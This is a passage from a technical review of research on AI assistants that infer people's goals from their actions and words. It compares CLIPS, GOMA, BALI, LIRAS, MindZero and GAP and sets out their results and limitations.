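| Maze: people | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – |
| Household: CLIPS | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Household: language only | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.96 | 1.33 |
| Household: actions only | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.30 |
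| Household: literal assistant | – | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.48 |

Guessing among four gems would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so actions alone revealed very little in the maze game. CLIPS could not have reached 1.00, because some problems leave several gems equally plausible. It still chose the right help almost every time, which is possible because different goals often call for the same key. Its goal estimates correlated with people's average judgments at 0.93, and its choices of help at 0.96. A typical participant's answers correlated with the average somewhat less, at 0.85 for goals and 0.87 for help.

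The comparison with actions alone is less favourable to CLIPS than the table suggests. In the main tests, every assistant stopped updating its estimate of the goal once the principal had given the last instruction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues did this so that the assistants had the same information as the human judges, but it removed the evidence that the actions-only version relied on. When they let the assistants keep updating, the actions-only version's precision in the maze game rose from 0.43 to 0.88, and its plans were only 15% longer than those of the original CLIPS. In the household, its plans were 3% longer than those of the original CLIPS, while those of CLIPS with updating were 12% longer. The researchers attribute the 12% figure to one problem in which CLIPS and the simulated principal got stuck in a loop, much as Bob and Alice had over the wine glass.

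These results fit the 2023 finding about timing. An instruction lets the assistant learn sooner what it could often have learned by watching longer. Even so, CLIPS with updating chose help more accurately than the actions-only version in both settings, and its precision and recall in the maze game were both 1.00.

### How far the results generalize

CLIPS handles language that NOPA could not, but with far fewer possible goals. The maze game has four and each household scenario has six or twelve, compared with 661 in Online Watch-And-Help. CLIPS needs the full list of goals in advance and checks every combination of goal, plan and command. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that this method fails when there are too many combinations. They suggest keeping a limited set of weighted guesses instead, as SIPS does, and using a language model to propose likely commands, which would then be evaluated with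 Bayes' rule.

The researchers also wrote much of each environment's model by hand, including the rules, the costs of actions and the list of actions worth mentioning. Some of these choices matched the test problems closely. In the household, they left out commands in which the principal describes their own next action, because none of the test instructions included one. Collins and colleagues illustrate CLIPS with "Can you prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough?", from which it would infer that the speaker is making pizza. But the experiments tested such joint instructions only in the maze game and cooking only in the household, so they didn't test joint instructions about cooking.

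People judged the maze problems, but CLIPS assisted only a simulated principal. This program followed a joint plan to the true goal, and carried on alone if the assistant's behaviour looked ten times more likely to be random than helpful. It never repeated or explained a request. The human studies in Watch-And-Help and NOPA were smaller, but their assistants worked with real people.

CLIPS also handles bad planning less well than SIPS because it relies on a Boltzmann policy. In the one maze problem where it inferred the wrong goal, the principal had taken an inefficient route, and CLIPS confidently gave the wrong help.

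The GPT-4V result is now mainly of historical interest. The model was a 2023 preview version, and it was given only the last frame of the animation that people watched. It often misread the image, naming keys that did not exist or failing to identify which door blocked which gem. Its reasoning about what keys are for was sound, though, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggested that a language model might do much better with a symbolic description of the maze.

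Later work supports that suggestion. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) adapted 16 of the CLIPS mazes into 20 problems and gave the layouts to language models as text. GPT-4o identified the principal's goal in 85% of cases when its prompt included seven worked examples of the reasoning, and in 50% with a plainer prompt. Human participants scored 80%. Twenty problems are too few to rank GPT-4o above people, and the scoring differs from that of the CLIPS tests. But the result shows that GPT-4V's near-chance score did not reflect a general limit of language models.

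### Why CLIPS does not ask

CLIPS cannot ask for clarification of an ambiguous request, the way a person often would. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025), a feature on Zhi-Xuan's research, nevertheless describes it as able to do so.

Adding questions to CLIPS's list of actions would not be enough, because its cost rule ignores the value of information. In the key example, an assistant that knew the goal would have a cost of 8 for yellow or 9 for blue, which averages 8.1 given the request. The best option without that knowledge costs 8.9, so a question that costs less than about 0.7 would be worth asking. CLIPS doesn't make this comparison. It calculates the cost of each action under each goal, assuming that the assistant will know the goal from the next step onwards. The answer to a question therefore appears to add nothing, and asking scores the same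 as standing still if both have the same cost.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing this rule with belief-space planning, in which the assistant considers how each action might change its knowledge as well as the world. It could then choose an action to learn from the principal's response. They also suggest letting the assistant use language, so that it could ask which red key the principal wants when the answer is worth the interruption.

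## Assistants that communicate and language models that infer goals, 2024 to 2026

CLIPS can interpret what the principal says but cannot reply. This mattered less in the CLIPS maze than it would in a real home, because both players could see everything and the assistant rarely had information the principal lacked. In a real kitchen, the cupboards are closed, so one person may know where the plates are while the other is looking in the wrong place.

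In *GOMA* (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment), Ying, Jha, Tenenbaum, Torralba, Shu and colleagues (2024) built an assistant for that situation. At every step, it decides whether to share a fact, ask about one or keep quiet.

### When to speak

GOMA infers the principal's goal from actions and messages, using the approach of the 2023 model that preceded CLIPS. It also keeps a set of guesses about the principal's beliefs, such as where the principal thinks the plates are. Two people in a home will hold different beliefs about many things, most of them irrelevant to the task, so GOMA looks only for facts that would change what somebody does next.

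To value a piece of news, the assistant plans twice on the principal's behalf, once with the principal's presumed beliefs and once with the news added. If the plans differ by more than the cost of talking, the news is worth sharing. To value a question, the assistant compares its own plans with and without something the principal probably knows:

R(share a fact) = KL(principal's plan after hearing it ‖ principal's plan before) − C

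R(ask about a fact) = KL(assistant's plan after learning it ‖ assistant's plan before) − C

R(say nothing) = 0

Each plan here is a set of probabilities for the next action. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two plans match and grows as they differ more. C is the penalty for speaking. The assistant picks the option with the highest value, so it speaks only if the best message changes a plan by more than C.

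Suppose, with invented numbers, that the plates are on the coffee table and C is 0.5. The principal seems 75% likely to look in the fridge next and 25% likely to try the coffee table. Hearing where the plates are would change those probabilities to 5% for the fridge and 95% for the coffee table. The divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.25) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.75), or 1.13, and subtracting C gives telling the principal a value of 0.63. If the principal were already 90% likely to try the coffee table, the divergence would be only 0.02, which is less than C, so the assistant would say nothing.

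The formula scores a message higher for changing the plan, even if the new plan is not much better, so a message that saves one step can score as highly as one that saves a long search. Ying and colleagues accept this because a message's effect on the whole task is hard to estimate. GOMA's questions cover only where objects are and how far the work has progressed, so the assistant still cannot ask which table the plates are for.

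In 25 simulated household scenarios, GOMA gave a speedup of 55.8%, which would cut a 100-step task to about 64 steps. This speedup includes the benefit of having a second agent share the work. GOMA did significantly better than a silent assistant, but the paper shows the silent assistant's speedup only in a chart.

Other assistants' messages helped less. One assistant mentioned objects at random, about 5.4 times per task, and did slightly better than the silent assistant because some of its messages happened to be useful. CoELA, a language-model agent that Tenenbaum and Shu had also helped develop, sent about three messages per task, all about its own part of the work. When the principal asked for a fork, CoELA would later report finding one, but it never mentioned having seen the things the principal was looking for.

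The drawback of talking is clearest in a version of the cooking game Overcooked in which the players work in separate rooms and hot food goes cold if they finish at different times. An assistant that followed a fixed rule, announcing every completed subgoal and regularly asking for updates, did worse than a silent one. The average penalty for steps, messages and cold food was 72.0 with the fixed-rule assistant, 65.1 with the silent one and 58.1 with GOMA.

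Twelve people then took the principal's place in the household, each completing one task alone and one with each of four assistants. GOMA again gave the largest speedup and received the best ratings. The assistant that mentioned random objects lost its small advantage over the silent one because people stopped reading its messages.

The participants also thought that GOMA understood their goal and CoELA did not, although both inferred goals by the same method. Participants seem to have judged understanding by what the assistant told them. Such ratings, which Watch-And-Help also used, are therefore weak evidence of how accurately an assistant infers goals.

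### Asking what someone wants

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), a system built by researchers at Yale that can ask about the goal itself. A person cooking with a robot might say "I want a quick Italian dinner" and put water on to boil. A language model proposes dishes that fit both the words and the actions, so BALI needs no fixed list of goals. It asks a question when its uncertainty, as a share of the maximum possible for that number of dishes, exceeds a threshold representing the burden of interrupting the person. The threshold jumps after each question and then falls steadily, which stops the robot from asking several in a row.

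In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI's top guess was right 57.5% of the time without questions and 75% to 79% of the time with them, depending on the language model. It asked roughly two questions per session. Gemini 2.5 Flash, choosing one action at a time without BALI's planning, was right 45.4% of the time and caused 11.4 unnecessary steps per session. BALI caused 4.9 without questions and 3.1 when it asked questions and used Gemini. However, the simulated cooks never made mistakes, and only three trials involved real people. The robot also took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step, which is slow for helping someone cook.

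A simpler approach is to tell a language model when to ask. Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Gricean Norms as a Basis for Effective Collaboration*, gave GPT-4 text descriptions of 25 CLIPS mazes and 55 instructions, 35 of them unclear in some way. They prompted GPT-4 to check each instruction against the norms of the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say enough, tell the truth, stay relevant and speak clearly. GPT-4 was to work out anything an instruction left out, and to ask and offer some options if an instruction was ambiguous, irrelevant or impossible.

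GPT-4 chose the right actions 95.3% of the time with the norms and 74.7% without them, although both prompts included 14 worked examples. In one maze, the human asked for "the red keys" when there were three red keys and two red doors in the way. GPT-4 fetched two keys with the norms and one without them.

The 95.3% is not comparable with CLIPS's scores. Saad and colleagues had GPT-4 describe its actions in words because it was poor at finding routes, and the first author alone scored the answers. The prompt also has GPT-4 ask a question whenever an instruction is ambiguous, whereas CLIPS can often resolve the ambiguity from the principal's movements. Still, the choice of prompt made a large difference, as it did in the same researchers' tests of GPT-4o.

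### Writing the model from a description

With CLIPS, researchers had to write the rules of each environment by hand. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, used a language model to write them instead. Tenenbaum, Zhi-Xuan and Lionel Wong were the senior authors. The system, LIRAS, starts from a written description of a situation and a series of images.

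The language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, first translates the description into a formal planning language, listing the types of object, the facts that can hold and the actions available. It then writes a model of the person, including their possible goals and what they can see. Next it reads each image square by square, and the software works out which action led from one image to the next. If the code does not run, the model tries again. Finally, an extended version of SIPS does the inverse planning, using a Boltzmann policy for the person's actions, and can infer beliefs, preferences and costs as well as goals.

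Ying and colleagues compared LIRAS's answers with human judgments on three kinds of puzzle. In one, a student walks around a campus looking for a food truck, and some trucks are out of sight. In another, an astronaut crosses different types of terrain to collect packages. The third is the maze of doors, keys and gems, with several changes to the rules. The table shows how well LIRAS, a version in which Gemini answered directly from the formal model, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 each correlated with people's average judgments.

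| Puzzle | What people judged | LIRAS | LIRAS without inverse planning | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks | Beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks | Desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Astronaut | Value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Astronaut | Cost of terrain | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze, usual rules | Goal | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze, two keys per door | Goal | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.73 |
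| Maze, reusable keys | Goal | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze, keys open doors of another colour | Goal | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |
| Maze, two players | Goal | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.81 |

The gap between the first two columns of figures is the best evidence here for inverse planning. Both versions used the same language model and the same kind of formal description, but Gemini could not do the inference on its own.

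LIRAS has a smaller lead over o3, averaging 0.77 to o3's 0.63, and most of that difference comes from the food trucks and the value of the packages. On the mazes, which test goal inference, o3 was close behind or slightly ahead except when keys were reusable. In one maze with reusable keys, a single key opened the way to two gems. People and LIRAS rated the two gems about equally likely, while the language models still favoured one. The two-player maze, where o3 scored higher, is the closest of the nine to the setting in which CLIPS assists.

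LIRAS infers mental states but does not assist anyone. It also needs a fairly complete description that lists the available actions and spells out rules people would take for granted, such as that nobody can walk through a building. It reads images one square at a time, which works for a grid but not for a photograph of a kitchen.

Tenenbaum has since coauthored *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026), a more theoretical response to the problem of building a new model for every situation. Chandra and colleagues point out that existing models each describe one kind of agent in one task. A model of someone in a maze, for instance, includes the fact that walls are solid, which is knowledge about walls rather than minds. They propose treating a theory of mind as a small programming language with words such as "knows" and "wants",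 in which a person writes a short program for each new situation. Their example is memo, a language several laboratories already use to build such models. The proposal is about how people think about one another, and the paper does not apply it to an assistant.

### Moving the inference into training

Inverse planning is slow when an assistant has to consider many goals at every step. MindZero, from Shu's group at Johns Hopkins University and collaborators at Peking University, does the expensive part in advance. Tenenbaum was not an author. Zhang and colleagues train a small language model to look at a person's actions so far and write down several possible goals, with a probability qᵢ for each. The model earns a reward for guesses that would explain the actions:

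Reward = Σ qᵢ × [log P(actions | goalᵢ) + log P(goalᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ × log qᵢ

The first sum favours goals that make the actions likely and are plausible to begin with. Without the plausibility term, the model could score well by putting every object in the house on its list. The second part is the entropy of the guesses, which rewards the model for spreading its guesses over different goals.

Together they reproduce Bayes' rule. Suppose that likelihood times prior is 0.03 for one goal and 0.01 for another. Putting all the probability on the first goal gives a reward of log 0.03, or −3.51, and splitting it evenly gives −3.36. The highest possible reward, −3.22, comes from probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which are the posterior over those two goals. The training therefore needs no record of people's actual goals, and the finished model can produce its guesses in one pass.

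In a simple gridworld, a planner computes the likelihoods, as in ordinary inverse planning. In the household setting, a much larger language model estimates them, so the small model learns from another model's predictions of what people with a given goal would do.

On Online Watch-And-Help, all the models passed their guesses to the same helping planner:

| Model inferring the goal | Speedup |
|---|---|
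| MindZero (trained from Qwen3-4B) | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-4B without the training | 2.3% |
| Random goal | −2.2% |

The test conditions differ from NOPA's, so these speedups cannot show which system helps more. The most informative comparison in the table is between Qwen3-4B before and after training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the model to give only its best guess, the speedup fell to 10.3%, which supports NOPA's approach of considering several goals at once. Removing the entropy term reduced the speedup to 5.2%.

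The small lead over Gemini is weaker evidence. The test had only 16 episodes, and the large models had to answer without extended reasoning because an assistant has to respond quickly. On separate multiple-choice questions about a household, extended reasoning raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 65.0% to 73.5%. The appendix also lists one apartment in both the training and test sets, although the main text describes the two sets as different.

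Twelve people then worked through four household tasks. Their speedup was 19.7% with MindZero and 23.4% with Gemini 3 Flash, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The untrained Qwen3-4B gave a speedup of only 2.6% and slowed people down on two of the four tasks. MindZero's practical advantage is coming close to Gemini's result with a model small enough to run locally.

### How much more reliable than a language model?

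In the 2025 thesis, Zhi-Xuan writes that CLIPS assists "with much higher levels of reliability than LLMs can on their own". That fits the original experiments, in which CLIPS was far better than GPT-4V at choosing how to help, but language models have improved a great deal since then.

Language models have become better at planning, and their weakness at it used to be one of the main reasons for pairing them with a separate planner. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested language models on 360 new planning tasks and checked every solution with a program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, the strongest conventional planner solved 234, and GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners. GPT-3.5 had solved none. The tasks state the goal, so they do not test whether a model can infer one, but the results undercut the assumption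 that a language model cannot work out a sensible plan.

Results from MindZero's gridworld give the thesis claim some support. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash produced no speedup there, because their guesses about the goal kept changing and the assistant kept turning around. MindZero produced a 24.5% speedup. The comparison was not quite even, because only MindZero's prompt included a hint that the person always picks up the nearer object first.

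Adding explicit inference to a newer model does not always help either. Zhang and colleagues also tested AutoToM, which wraps Bayesian inference around a language model. It raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on the household questions from 67.2% to 80.2%, the best result of any system. On the gridworld questions it lowered Gemini's accuracy from 68.0% to 47.0%, though AutoToM had to work from a text version of the images.

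None of these studies compared CLIPS itself with a newer language model. The claim is well supported for the model that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested in the maze, but o3's results on the mazes and Gemini's results with real people make it doubtful for language models in general in 2026.

### Known goals and ignored habits

Patel and Chernova (2026) make a different criticism, from robotics, in *Robots That Take Initiative*. They name Watch-And-Help and NOPA among the methods that infer a goal and then plan towards it. They object that such methods need a complete list of possible goals and past actions labelled with the right goal. They also object that the methods help only with the current task, once they have inferred it with fairly high confidence, and ignore habits. Someone who makes coffee at eight every morning, always with cream and sugar, gets no help until they have started making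 it, and no help with the cream until they reach for it.

The objection about waiting for certainty is too strong for NOPA, which can hand over a plate before it knows which table the plate is for. The objection about labels does apply to NOPA's neural network, but not to MindZero, which is trained using only the actions.

Listing the possible goals is a harder problem. With LIRAS, researchers don't have to code the list by hand, but the system still needs a description that makes the possible goals clear. MindZero's household prompt names five types of task and the objects and locations that a goal can include. BALI comes closer to an open list, and *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) has the robot choose the candidate goals. Neither LIRAS nor MindZero learns a person's habits or prepares for a task that has not started.

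Patel and Chernova's own system, GAP, combines goal inference with a memory of routines. A language model compiles a list of goals from logs of a household's past activity. GAP learns how the person usually carries out each goal, infers the current goal from their actions, and predicts which goal will come next and when.

They tested GAP on several weeks of activity in three simulated households, with a language model deciding how the person would react to each of the robot's actions. GAP saved 17.7% of the person's actions, after subtracting those spent undoing its mistakes. A robot that knew the future would have saved 44.4%. STREAK, an earlier method that predicts actions from routines without inferring goals, had scored well against fixed recordings. When the simulated person reacted to it, STREAK created more work than it saved, because it kept learning from a home that its own mistakes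 had rearranged.
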